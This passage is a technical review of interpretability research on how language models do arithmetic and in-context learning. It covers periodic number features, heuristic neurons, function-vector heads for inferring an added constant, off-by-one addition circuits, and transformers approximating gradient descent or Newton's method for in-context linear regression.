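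The Anthropic researchers also tested the exact path in an academic citation, where the addition is less obvious. The journal's volume was 36, and its first volume would fall in 1960, so the model had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year, 1995. When they replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The last digit changed as 9 + 9 = 18 requires and the rest of the year stayed the same, so in this one example the intervention changed the remainder without changing the approximate size. The intervention is stronger evidence than the tracing diagram, because the diagram describes a substitute model that only approximates the original.

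### Partial sums in three-number problems

The parts of an answer can also be intermediate results. To add 1 + 3 + 4, a model might first compute 4 and then 8. The 4 is a step towards the answer, whereas "even" and "about 8" describe the answer itself.

Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for such partial sums. They studied Pythia-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, MPT-7B and OPT-6.7B on three-number problems that followed a worked example, as in "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =". Applying the logit lens to Pythia-12B, they found both a + b and b + c from the worked example a + b + c, mainly at the equals signs and in late layers. Even there, each was the top prediction in only a minority of prompts. A model adding from left to right would need a + b but not b + c.

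Polyakov and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use these sums to solve the new problem. Information from the worked example reaches the final equals sign in the middle layers, before the partial sums become readable. *All for One* (2025) also found no sign that models solve three-number problems by computing intermediate results one after another across layers.

They argue that the worked example mainly supplies a format. They used only problems that Pythia-12B solved with the example and failed without it, so accuracy started at 100%. Changing the example's answer to a wrong number cut accuracy to 37.4%, and writing the right answer as a word ("eight") cut it to 30.6%. The stronger evidence is that the model still solved 69.4% of the problems after they replaced the example's three numbers with unrelated words or symbols, which shows that the example can help without being correct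 arithmetic.

### Many narrow heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general method. Many neurons each respond to a narrow pattern and slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit it. One neuron in Llama-3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number is even or leaves a certain remainder. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each add a little to the score of 158.

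In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the middle and late feed-forward parts to do arithmetic. An automated procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues then silenced all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. The drop was partial because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

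They call the wave account "only a partial view", but the two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that responds more strongly to even numbers could be reading the period-2 wave, and the matching procedure would count it as a heuristic whether or not it does. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) lists Nikankin and colleagues among the studies that found periodic number codes. The accounts differ on how the model handles size, since a neuron for results from 150 to 180 behaves like a local window rather than a wave. They also differ on whether one procedure covers all sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark concede that some of the Llama-3-8B neurons look unlike anything they found in GPT-J.

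The two accounts have similar consequences for how the answer forms. A range or a remainder alone leaves many candidates, and the model reaches one number by adding up the scores. The model errors that Nikankin and colleagues analyzed also suggest this. Problems that the model got wrong had slightly more matching heuristics than those it got right, but the heuristics added less in total to the correct answer's score.

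### One estimate or two parts

Nikankin and colleagues also trained linear probes to pick the answer to an arithmetic problem out of 1,000 possible ones. In Llama-3-8B, the probes succeeded at the last token from layer 16 onwards, about halfway up. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that the answer becomes readable at a consistent layer whether the problem is written in symbols, Python code or words. However, a linear probe can combine a rough size with a remainder itself, because it adds up weighted evidence. It could therefore find 59 in a state that contains "about 60" and "ends in 9" before the model has combined them, so these results don't establish that the answer forms at one depth.

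The logit-lens curves from GPT-2-XL have the opposite problem, because they make an answer assembled from separate parts look like one that is gradually refined. Zhou and colleagues' filters distinguish between these possibilities, and the results suggest that two parts are combined. The result of swapping a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku also supports this.

The order in which the model computes approximate size and parity is less certain. In GPT-2-XL, predictions come within 10 of the sum by layers 20–30, and the clearest parity signal in the worked example appears at layer 33. That fits the order reported for y = 2x + 3 in Llama-3-8B, but Zhou and colleagues didn't plot parity by layer, and the logit lens could miss an earlier signal. All of these models also had both numbers in the prompt, whereas Hu and colleagues, who also report a parity direction, studied a number that the model has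 to infer.

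## Inferring from examples which number to add

Hu and colleagues studied the task y = x + k, where x is between 1 and 100, k is between 1 and 30, and the model must infer k from five examples. If the examples are 13 → 20, 55 → 62 and three more pairs with the same difference, then k is 7 and the query 28 → should give 35. Prompts for different values of k share a format and draw x from the same range, so the tasks differ only in k. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama-3-8B that Meta trained further to follow instructions, answered 87% of the prompts correctly.

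The model has to find k and then add it to x. Most of the experiments concern the first step, so they show more about how the model represents the rule than about how it computes 35.

### Three heads that carry k

A function vector, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents a rule as a single vector. To build one for k = 7, Hu and colleagues used 100 prompts with that k, with each number from 1 to 100 as the query once. They averaged each chosen attention head's output at the final arrow over these prompts and summed the averages. Then they added this sum to the residual stream of a prompt containing only "28 →". If the model then produces 35, these heads carry k. The vector can't just contain the answer, because it averages over 100 different queries.

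To choose the heads, they gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a weight between 0 and 1, and an optimiser adjusted the weights to minimise

L = prediction error + λ × (sum of all weights)

with λ = 0.05. The prediction error here is the model's error on prompts without examples, once it has received the weighted sum of head averages. The second term makes every weight costly, so a head keeps a substantial weight only if it improves the predictions. The solution was sparse: 33 heads ended with weights above 0.2, and the other 991 all fell below 0.01. The plain sum of the 33 heads' outputs gave 85% accuracy without any examples in the prompt. An older method, which ranks heads by how much each one helps when patched alone, reached 31% with its top 33. The optimised weights also worked for five values of k that played no part in the fitting.

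Some of the 33 heads might carry only information common to all the tasks, so Hu and colleagues mean-ablated them layer by layer to see which ones carry k.

| Layers whose heads keep their information about k | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No intervention (five examples in the prompt) | 87% |
| All layers | 85% |
| 13 and 15 | 83% |
| 15 only | 71% |
| 13 only | 27% |
| 14 only | 3% |
| All except 13 and 15 | 5% |

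This table shows which heads carry k, but not when the answer forms. Hu and colleagues inserted every vector at the same point, a third of the way up the model, whichever layers its heads came from. The remaining two-thirds of the layers then had to add k to x. The table therefore doesn't show that about a quarter of the answer forms at layer 13 and most of the rest at layer 15.

The low figure for layer 13 may reflect a weak signal rather than incomplete information about k. Three heads in the two layers stood out: heads 1 and 2 of layer 15 and head 6 of layer 13. A single head's output is too small to have much effect, so the researchers scaled it up. Head 6 of layer 13 gave 66% accuracy by itself when its output was multiplied by five, so layer 13 already contains a fairly good, if faint, version of k. With similar scaling, the two heads in layer 15 gave 83% and 85%, and no other head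 in these layers got above 19%.

Without scaling, the three heads together gave 79%. Hu and colleagues also mean-ablated them in ordinary prompts with five examples, and accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Ablating three other heads from the 33 almost never had a noticeable effect. The model clearly relies on the original three, but it still solved nearly half of the problems without their information about k, so some of that information must reach the answer by another route.

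Not every model needs two layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model from the same company, the heads of a single layer are enough. In Qwen-2.5-7B, from Alibaba, the same method recovers much less of the model's accuracy. Tokenisation could be one reason. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, report that Qwen-2.5-7B splits numbers into single digits, whereas Llama-3-8B has one token for each number below 1,000. If the answer is 35, Qwen therefore has to produce only the 3 at the final arrow, and a vector added there may not help it produce the 5.

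### Six directions, one of them for parity

Each head's output has 128 dimensions. Hu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 30 average outputs of each head to find the directions along which those outputs varied most. Six directions accounted for 97% of the variation. When they kept only those six in each of the three heads, accuracy was 76%, compared with 79% for the full outputs.

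After a change of axes, each of the six coordinates varied as a wave in k, with periods 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. Models use similar waves to represent numbers in ordinary addition. The two waves of period 10 differ in phase, so together they determine k's last digit. The waves of period 25 and 50 distinguish numbers with the same last digit, such as 7 and 17. The researchers call the four directions with periods of 10 or less the unit subspace and the other two the magnitude subspace.

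Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* that when tasks differ along only a few dimensions, the recoverable information about the task should occupy a small subspace. The code for k fits this prediction, although it takes six directions to represent one unknown number, since waves need more dimensions than a straight line would. Tang and colleagues add that finding such a subspace doesn't mean finding the whole circuit. The model's remaining 43% accuracy without the three heads illustrates this.

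Interventions confirmed the division between last digit and size. When Hu and colleagues kept only the unit subspace of the strongest head, the model often gave wrong answers, but few of them had the wrong last digit. Removing the unit subspace made last-digit errors common, and they accounted for nearly all the wrong answers. The rule therefore has separate parts, but there is no sign that one layer supplies a rough k and a later one its parity, because all three heads, including the one in layer 13, have waves with the same six periods.

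The direction with period 2 tracks whether k is odd or even, and Hu and colleagues call it the parity direction. It describes the rule rather than the answer, whose parity also depends on x. Removing this direction from the strongest head barely raised the error rate for either parity or the full answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that parity may be relatively easy to get right, since a random choice succeeds half the time.

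This explanation doesn't fit the result well. A model that guessed parity would get it wrong on half of the prompts, which would make the whole answer wrong each time. Accuracy could not exceed 50%, and errors would rise sharply.

A better explanation is that the parity direction is redundant. The two period-10 coordinates already determine k's last digit, and therefore its parity. The period-5 wave can't supply the parity, because it has the same value at 2 and 7. The unit-subspace experiment supports this explanation. Removing all four short-period directions ruined the last digit, so the magnitude directions can't replace them. When only the parity direction is removed, the last digit must come from the other three, and only the period-10 pair distinguishes odd from even.

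The parity direction could still make the model more robust to noise. Neighbouring digits are only 36° apart on a circle of period 10 but at opposite extremes on a wave of period 2, so it takes more noise to turn a 7 into an 8 when both signals are present. Removing only the period-10 pair would show how much the model can do with the parity direction. Removing all three directions should push the parity error rate towards 50%.

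Other experiments indicate that models actually use such waves. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), probes trained on ordinary addition identified waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 at layer 18 of a Llama model. Changing those waves to encode a different number steered the model's answers on tasks the probes weren't trained on, including one about days of the week.

### Corrections between examples

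Hu and colleagues also traced where the heads get k. The strongest head reads mainly from the examples' answer tokens. In a prompt whose five examples had different values of k, the signal from each answer token matched that example's own y − x. The subtraction must therefore happen at each example separately, in layers below 15, before the head collects the results at the final arrow.

Hu and colleagues then measured how strongly each answer token signalled the correct k, over 100 prompts for each k, and correlated these strengths between positions. On average, across the ten pairs formed by five examples, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 and the positive ones to only 0.27. If one example's signal is too weak, others tend to be stronger, which they call self-correction.

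If five independent signals each have a variance of 1, their total has a variance of 5. With these correlations, the variance of the total falls to 5 + 2 × (0.27 − 2.01), or about 1.5.

This correction happens across examples, not across layers as the name might suggest. All the measurements come from one depth, the input to a head in layer 15, and compare different positions in the prompt, so they provide no evidence that later layers refine an estimate made by earlier ones. They are also only correlations, and Hu and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

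### Layers 13 and 15 in two experiments

The same layers appear in *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, where heads in layers 13 and 15 became strongly active after the author ablated earlier ones. It is unclear whether both experiments found the same heads, because the y = 2x + 3 experiment used the base version of Llama-3-8B, twelve examples and a single rule, and its write-up doesn't list individual heads.

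For y = 2x + 3, copying the state that enters layer 12 was enough to make the model roughly double a new number, but for y = x + k, almost no information about k came from the important heads outside layers 13 and 15. These results are consistent if the model recognises doubling earlier than it determines an exact offset. Mean-ablating the three heads on prompts for y = 2x + 3, 2x + 5 and 2x + 8 would test this. If the heads carry the offset, the model should still roughly double its input but no longer add the right amount.

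### Off-by-one addition

Ye and colleagues studied a task with a two-step rule. The prompt contains false sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and the model has to complete "3 + 3 =" with 7. All six models they tested learned to do this from examples to some extent, and the more recent ones, including Llama-3-8B, were nearly perfect with eight examples. The researchers kept the correct answer out of the example answers so that the models couldn't copy it.

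This task is an unusually clear test of the order of the model's steps, because the ordinary sum is a specific wrong answer. If the model first computes the ordinary sum, 6, and then adds one, the 6 should be visible at some layer. The model's answer at that layer would be only one away from the right answer but have the wrong parity.

In Gemma-2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers, Ye and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by path patching. This is a form of activation patching in which the change to one component can affect only a chosen target, such as the output or another head. They replaced activations with those from a matching prompt of true sums and checked whether 7 went back to 6. They propose the following sequence:

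1. At the equals sign of an example, as in 1 + 1 =, the model prepares the ordinary answer, 2.
2. The next token is 3. Heads that attend from this token to the equals sign before it register the mismatch.
3. At the final equals sign, other heads read the mismatch from the example answers and write "+1". Ye and colleagues call these function induction heads.
4. Heads in the last two layers weigh the two candidates, 6 and 7.

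The function induction heads lie between layers 25 and 39. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When the researchers ablated six of these heads, that rate fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Ablating six random heads changed little. In the main test, they replaced each head's output with its output on true sums, which might have pushed the model towards the ordinary answer. But setting the outputs to zero gave the same result, so the model must have the ordinary sum available without these heads.

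Ye and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the scores of the ordinary and off-by-one answers through the layers, once with false sums in the prompt and once with true ones. The curves for the two prompts were similar until about layer 25. With false sums, the ordinary answer's lead over the off-by-one answer began to shrink sharply only after layer 38. One of the most important heads for the +1 is in layer 39.

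A further experiment used addition in base 8, where 13 + 35 is 50 rather than the base-10 answer, 48, because 3 + 5 carries a 1. Gemma-2 9B gave the base-10 answer in 68% of the cases that needed an adjustment and corrected both digits in only 16%. With the six heads ablated, it gave the base-10 answer in all 300 prompts, including 200 that needed an adjustment. This again suggests that the model first computes an ordinary sum, which later heads sometimes adjust.

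These results make a good case that the ordinary sum comes before the +1. It is less clear whether the model finishes the sum by layer 25, since similar curves show only that it treats the two prompts alike up to that point. Most of the heads involved in the +1 also help on true sums, by raising the score of the correct answer or lowering that of the number below it, so they may still be refining the ordinary sum in late layers. Ye and colleagues did not analyse the feed-forward parts in detail, and the heads in their circuit account for 78% of the change in the scores. They also located these heads using prompts with four examples, on which the model was right only 33% of the time.

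The +1 is the combined effect of nine heads. To see what each head writes, the researchers added its output to a prompt like "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally repeat the number. One head raised the score of the next number up, another raised the scores of all larger digits, and others lowered the score of the original number or the one below it. The heads score candidates much as in ordinary addition, except that each scores them relative to a number the model already has.

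The position of the heads also fits a two-step process. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the function induction heads are in layers 23 and 26, whereas Hu and colleagues found the heads for y = x + k in layers 13 and 15 of the instruction-tuned version. In off-by-one addition, the model has to compute the number to be shifted, which is already in the prompt for y = x + k.

This suggests another way to read the result for y = 2x + 3. The model might compute exactly 2x, with later heads retrieving the +3 from the examples. The patched run had no examples, so those heads would have nothing to retrieve and the output would stay at 2x, which is always even. Adding 3 would make the answer odd without a separate oddness feature. For a query of 40, this account predicts exactly 80 in nearly every run, while a rough "about 2x" feature should also produce 79 and 81. The published results don't distinguish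 between the two. One reason for caution is that a plus sign indicates which ordinary operation to start from, but a list of pairs has no such cue for doubling.

Parity may also affect how well a model handles these shifts. When Ye and colleagues varied the size of the shift, Gemma-2 9B usually did better with even shifts than with odd ones. They don't explain why. Only odd shifts change the parity of the ordinary sum, so one possible explanation is that the model can't easily overwrite a parity signal it has already written.

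### How the examples' contributions combine

The attention heads that Hu and colleagues described gather one signal from each example. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) asked whether examples contribute independently or affect one another first. They studied Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, including capitalisation, country to capital and present to past tense. To test which connections were sufficient, they replaced the information passed between chosen positions with information from random prompts.

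In the simplest circuit, information flows from each example's input to its own output, and from those outputs and the query to the final position. This circuit recovered at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and country to capital. Adding connections between examples raised the figure to at least 90% on all five tasks. These connections operate mainly in the lower half of the layers, while the final position gathers most of its information in the middle and upper layers.

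Connections between examples matter most when single examples are ambiguous. Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the present and past tense, so "put → put" fits both the past-tense task and plain copying. With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model was still 95% accurate. The simple circuit, which was 93% accurate on ordinary past-tense prompts, fell to 56% and mostly made copying errors. Bakalova and colleagues found that, for the model to succeed, its representations of the clear examples have to incorporate information about the ambiguous ones, which they then override. The representations of the ambiguous examples don't need to change.

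*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, from the same research group, examines what happens at the final position. For each example, the researchers computed a separate function vector by preventing the final position from attending to the others. They then fitted the function vector of the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The fit was close, with a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction) and a mean R² of at least 0.875. Adding the fitted sum to prompts without examples reproduced most of the real vector's effect.

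Context mostly changes how much attention the heads give each example. On a past-tense task where three of the ten examples were clear, those three received 32% of the attention when the examples could not exchange information, close to the 30% an even split would give. When the examples could exchange information, the share rose to 61%. In further tests, this shift in attention accounted for most of the improvement in the function vector, while changes in what each example contributes had smaller and less consistent effects.

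This kind of addition combines evidence from several examples into one rule. Neither the addition nor a good Bayesian fit shows that the rule is itself a sum of separate features, and the researchers note that later layers may use the vector in non-linear ways.

Once the model knows that the task is to add something, the single pair 13 → 20 is enough to determine k in y = x + k. But no single pair determines both the slope and the intercept of a relation like y = 2x + 3, so no example can identify the task on its own, as a clear verb can, and the model has to compare pairs somewhere. Cutting the connections between examples should therefore hurt performance much more on y = 2x + 3 than on y = x + 7.

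## Linear regression from examples: an estimate that improves layer by layer

Finding a slope and an offset requires comparing examples, and researchers have studied this most closely in small transformers trained only for this task. Each training prompt is a list of pairs (x, y) followed by a new x, the query. Every pair follows the rule y = w·x, where x and w are lists of d numbers and w·x means w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The researchers draw a new w for every prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs. The same rule can include an offset if one of the numbers in x is always 1. For y = 2x + 3 with x = 28, the input is (28, 1) and w is (2, 3).

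The model outputs a number instead of a token, and training minimises its squared error. A slightly wrong w gives a slightly wrong answer, so an estimate can improve gradually, unlike a parity bit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives another reason to study this task: statisticians already know the best answers. When the examples contain no noise, the natural choice is least squares, which picks the w with the smallest total squared error on the examples.

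### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from a guess for w and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

then a step of size η is

w ← w + η Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

Starting from w = 0, the first step gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query x_q is then

w·x_q = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

A single head of linear attention can compute this sum. An ordinary head compares the query with each earlier position, puts the comparisons through a softmax, and uses the results to weight what it copies. Linear attention leaves out the softmax. If the head compares positions by multiplying x_q by xᵢ, and copies yᵢ, its output is the sum above, with η built into its weights. The layer also subtracts its prediction for each example from that example's y, so that the next layer can take another step using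 the remaining error.

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) constructed weights that carry out one step of gradient descent. They also trained linear-attention models on regression, and these either learned the same weights or behaved much like linear models fitted by gradient descent.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that a single layer achieves the lowest possible training error by implementing one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning multiplies the step by a matrix, which can make it longer in some directions than in others. For deeper models with L layers, they proved only that L such steps correspond to certain critical points, where the slope of the training objective is zero. Training could settle at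 one of these points, but better solutions may exist elsewhere.

### Two methods on the same data

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the true w is 2, Σx² = 5 and Σxy = 10. With η = 0.1, the first step from zero gives w = 0.1 × 10 = 1. Each later step is w ← w + 0.1 × (10 − 5w), which halves the remaining error.

The exact answer is 10/5. With several inputs, the 5 becomes a matrix, S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, and dividing by it means finding its inverse. Newton's iteration approximates the inverse by a matrix M, using only multiplication and subtraction:

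M ← 2M − MSM, with w = M Σ yᵢxᵢ

Starting from M = 0.1 again gives w = 1. The next M is 0.2 − 0.1 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which gives w = 1.5.

| Steps | Gradient descent: w | Error | Newton: w | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 1.992 | 0.008 |

Each Newton iteration squares the error, measured as a fraction of w, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and then 1/256. Three iterations therefore reduce the error as much as seven steps of gradient descent, and four reduce it as much as fifteen.

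With only one unknown, gradient descent could catch up by using a step size of 0.2, which reaches 2 in one step. With many unknowns, no single step size suits every direction if the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S, measures this imbalance. Gradient descent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to κ, while Newton's iteration needs about log κ steps to overcome the imbalance. Newton's iteration is called a second-order method because it uses the curvature of the error, which S describes, as well as its slope.

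### Matching layers to steps

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines which method a trained model resembles. The model was GPT-2-style, with ordinary softmax attention and 12 layers, numbered from 1. Each prompt had up to 40 examples, with 20 inputs per example.

A separate linear probe was trained to predict the answer from each layer of the frozen model. The probes' error fell with depth, especially between layers 3 and 8, and levelled off as their predictions approached the least-squares answer.

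Fu and colleagues then compared each layer with each method. For a given prompt, they listed the layer's errors as the number of examples grew, did the same for the method after a given number of steps, and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists. They matched each layer to the number of steps with the highest average similarity. Layer 3 matched two Newton iterations, layer 5 matched eight, layer 7 matched 14 and layer 9 matched 20, an increase of three per layer. The matching number of gradient-descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

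These step counts are stronger evidence for a second-order method than the similarity scores are. At layer 9, the best similarity was 0.993 for Newton's iteration and 0.986 for gradient descent. Gradient descent passes through similar errors, but a model that took one gradient step per layer would need far more than 12 layers to reduce the error as much.

A harder test supports the same conclusion. Fu and colleagues made the inputs vary 100 times as much in half the directions as in the other half, and chose new directions for every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer matched about 21 Newton iterations by its last layers, as it had on the easier data. A preconditioner fixed during training could not explain this, because the directions that need longer steps change from prompt to prompt.

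Fu and colleagues don't claim that the model specifically runs Newton's iteration, since BFGS, another method that uses curvature, also improved at a rate similar to the model's across layers. They proved that a transformer can carry out k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but their trained model can't be using that construction. With 12 layers, the construction would complete only four iterations, while the trained model matched the result of 20 iterations by layer 9.

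### Two weaknesses of the comparison

Similar errors don't show which algorithm the model uses, because every method that converges ends at the same least-squares answer, and the last layers therefore match all of them. The count of three iterations per layer also depends on where Newton's iteration starts. From a poor first M, it takes many iterations to get close, and training could give the model a better starting point.

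The trained readout may also contribute to the improvement. Suppose a model carries out plain gradient descent on the data above, and its residual stream still holds the first two estimates, 1 and 1.5. A linear readout can compute 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, the exact answer, although the model has taken only one step beyond its first estimate. This extrapolation is exact only if the error shrinks by the same factor on every prompt. With varied data the gain would be smaller, but the model could still seem to converge faster than its gradient descent steps do.

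Fu and colleagues fitted the same kind of readout to each layer of a 10-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that processes examples one at a time and has a limited memory. The readout at the first layer did as well as the full network. Retraining a readout therefore doesn't produce a falling error curve by itself, though it might change how steep the curve is in a transformer.

In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained separate linear-attention models with one to six layers and examined their outputs, so they didn't need to add readouts. They kept w fixed and varied one number in the query. Within the range seen in training, the outputs fell between those of Newton's iteration and a third-order version that cubes the relative error at each step.

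Outside that range, the outputs of the models without layer normalisation stopped following the correct straight line. Gradient descent and Newton's iteration both estimate w and multiply it by the query, so their predictions remain linear in the query however large it is. These models therefore only approximated such a method on familiar inputs.

### Algorithms read from the weights

A model's weights can provide more direct evidence than its errors. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear-attention models to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. When the model could use all the data, one head per layer was enough, and each layer's weights reduced to little more than three numbers.

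The remaining calculation can be written as two pairs of updates. Apart from the sign convention for the output, each layer changes the query and the answer by

x_q ← x_q − c S x_q

answer ← answer + c Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_q)

and changes the examples by

xᵢ ← xᵢ − c′ S xᵢ

yᵢ ← yᵢ − c′ Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ·xᵢ)

where c and c′ are scaling factors and all the right-hand sides use the values from before the layer. Lutz and colleagues ran this rule alongside the trained models and compared the internal states after every layer. The mean squared difference stayed below 0.0006.

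The first pair of updates removes part of the query and adds that part's contribution to the answer. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and c = 0.1, the layer removes 0.1 × 5 × 3 = 1.5 from the query and adds 0.1 × 10 × 3 = 3 to the answer. The examples follow the rule y = 2x, so 3 is the correct output for the 1.5 removed. The other 1.5 is left for later layers. At every layer, the answer is correct for the part of the query processed so far.

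The second pair shrinks the example inputs most in the directions where they vary most. This makes their variation more even across directions, which lets later layers converge faster. The outputs change to match, so the altered examples still follow the original rule.

Von Oswald and colleagues had already described the same update for predicting a single number, naming it GD++ and interpreting it as preconditioned gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues object that gradient descent adjusts an estimate of w, whereas nothing in the model's training indicates that a w exists. They also note that the evening-out of the data resembles Newton's iteration, and prove that the number of layers needed grows with log κ.

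The disagreement is partly about what to call the method. Each layer takes something like a gradient step, but on data that earlier layers have rescaled, and the rescaling lets the estimate converge as fast as it would under a second-order method. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's iteration. However, Lutz and colleagues extracted their rule from models without softmax or feed-forward parts, so it may not describe the 12-layer model.

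A trained transformer may also use an exact formula instead of repeated steps. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, studied one input with a slope and an offset, the same form as y = 2x + 3. The least-squares prediction is

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(x_q − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the means of the examples, V is the variance of x, and C is the covariance of x and y. Hagiwara designed a transformer that computes this in two layers:

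1. The first layer finds the means and subtracts them from the data.
2. The second layer finds V and C. Layer normalisation, a standard operation that divides a vector by its own spread, supplies the division C/V.

For the pairs (13, 29) and (86, 175), the means are 49.5 and 102, and C/V is 2664.5/1332.25 = 2. For a query of 28, the estimate is 102 + 2 × (28 − 49.5) = 59.

After the first layer, the place where the answer will form already holds the negative of the mean of y. A readout there would give 102 at this point and 59 after the second layer. The falling error looks like refinement, as it does in the logit-lens curves from GPT-2-XL, but the two layers compute different parts of the formula.

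Hagiwara also reports a trained model that uses this construction, after allowing for different weights that compute the same function. The training conditions favoured this solution because the model learned to reproduce the least-squares answer itself, and a penalty on the size of the weights encouraged a compact calculation. The formula is also much simpler with one input than with 20, where the model would have to invert a matrix.

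### When a model stores the rule

None of these calculations requires the model to write down w. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that most earlier work describes models that predict the answer without first predicting w. But patching experiments have found that some regression models store the rule in a form that also works on other queries.

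Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small GPT-2-style models on rules with six inputs. They copied the state at an example's y into a placeholder at the start of another prompt, which otherwise contained only a query. With the copied state, a three-layer model had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The state therefore contained much of the information about the rule, but the model did better when given the examples.

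Layer 2 was usually the best source. In one of its heads, each x position attended mainly to the y just before it, and each y position attended to itself and the previous y. The model could therefore update a stored rule with each new example. After this layer, states for three rules began to form separate clusters, though these still overlapped.

Yang and colleagues varied the number of inputs, the depth of the model and the number of examples. The stored rule was clearest in models with three to five layers and rules with four to seven inputs. In several settings it was strongest after about four examples, shortly before the model's ordinary error levelled off. After that, the information spread over more of the prompt. In deeper models it also spread over more layers. In an ordinary eight-layer model, copying any single state worked hardly better than guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest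 that a deeper model can approximate the least-squares answer directly and has less need for a stored rule.

The researchers also trained an eight-layer model to store the rule at a chosen layer by adding the error on the patched prompt to the training objective. The copied state then worked nearly as well as a full set of examples, as long as the chosen layer was not too early. Accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changed, so the model can do this task with or without a compact copy of the rule.

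The best layer for copying also depends on the kind of rule. One of their tasks was y = ax + b modulo 1,000, with a from 1 to 3 and b from 0 to 2. This gives only nine possible rules, so the model can choose from a list instead of estimating a continuous quantity. For this task, the best layer was usually near the end of the model.

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Han, Song and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on a task that combines discrete information (which inputs matter) with continuous information (their weights). Each example had 16 inputs, divided into four groups of four, and only one group affected y. A model that identifies the group needs about four examples to find the weights, while one that doesn't may need up to 16.

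From layer 5 onwards, the states for the four groups formed separate clusters. When Han and colleagues replaced a prompt's layer-5 state with its own group's average state, the error fell. Replacing it with another group's average made the error much larger. The model had therefore identified the relevant inputs by layer 5, and later layers used that information to compute the answer.

A model trained on a mixture of ordinary linear, sparse linear and other regression tasks didn't form such clear clusters, even though it performed well on most of the tasks. Pruning experiments showed that these tasks relied on many of the same attention heads. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has little need to represent tasks separately when one procedure can solve them all. In that case, a model can perform well even with weak task vectors, as Yang and colleagues' deeper models did.

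### A rule stored as a combined example

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) connects stored rules with the step-by-step methods. It analyses linear-attention models in which x and y are separate tokens, as in a language model. At certain critical points of the training loss, the first layer joins each y to its x, and the remaining layers run GD++.

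If an arrow token separates x from y, the first layer also writes a weighted sum of the examples at the arrow. Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector is such a sum, and that later layers treat it as an extra example. For instance, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) add up to (3, 6), which also follows the rule y = 2x. The task vector would then contain a made-up example instead of w, and the steps of GD++ could use it like any other example.

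Experiments on the arrow have given conflicting results. Yang and colleagues found no stored rule when they put an extra token between x and y, and suggest that language models use arrows because they have learned what arrows mean. Dong and colleagues let every token read from the whole prompt, whereas tokens in GPT-2-style models can't read from later ones.

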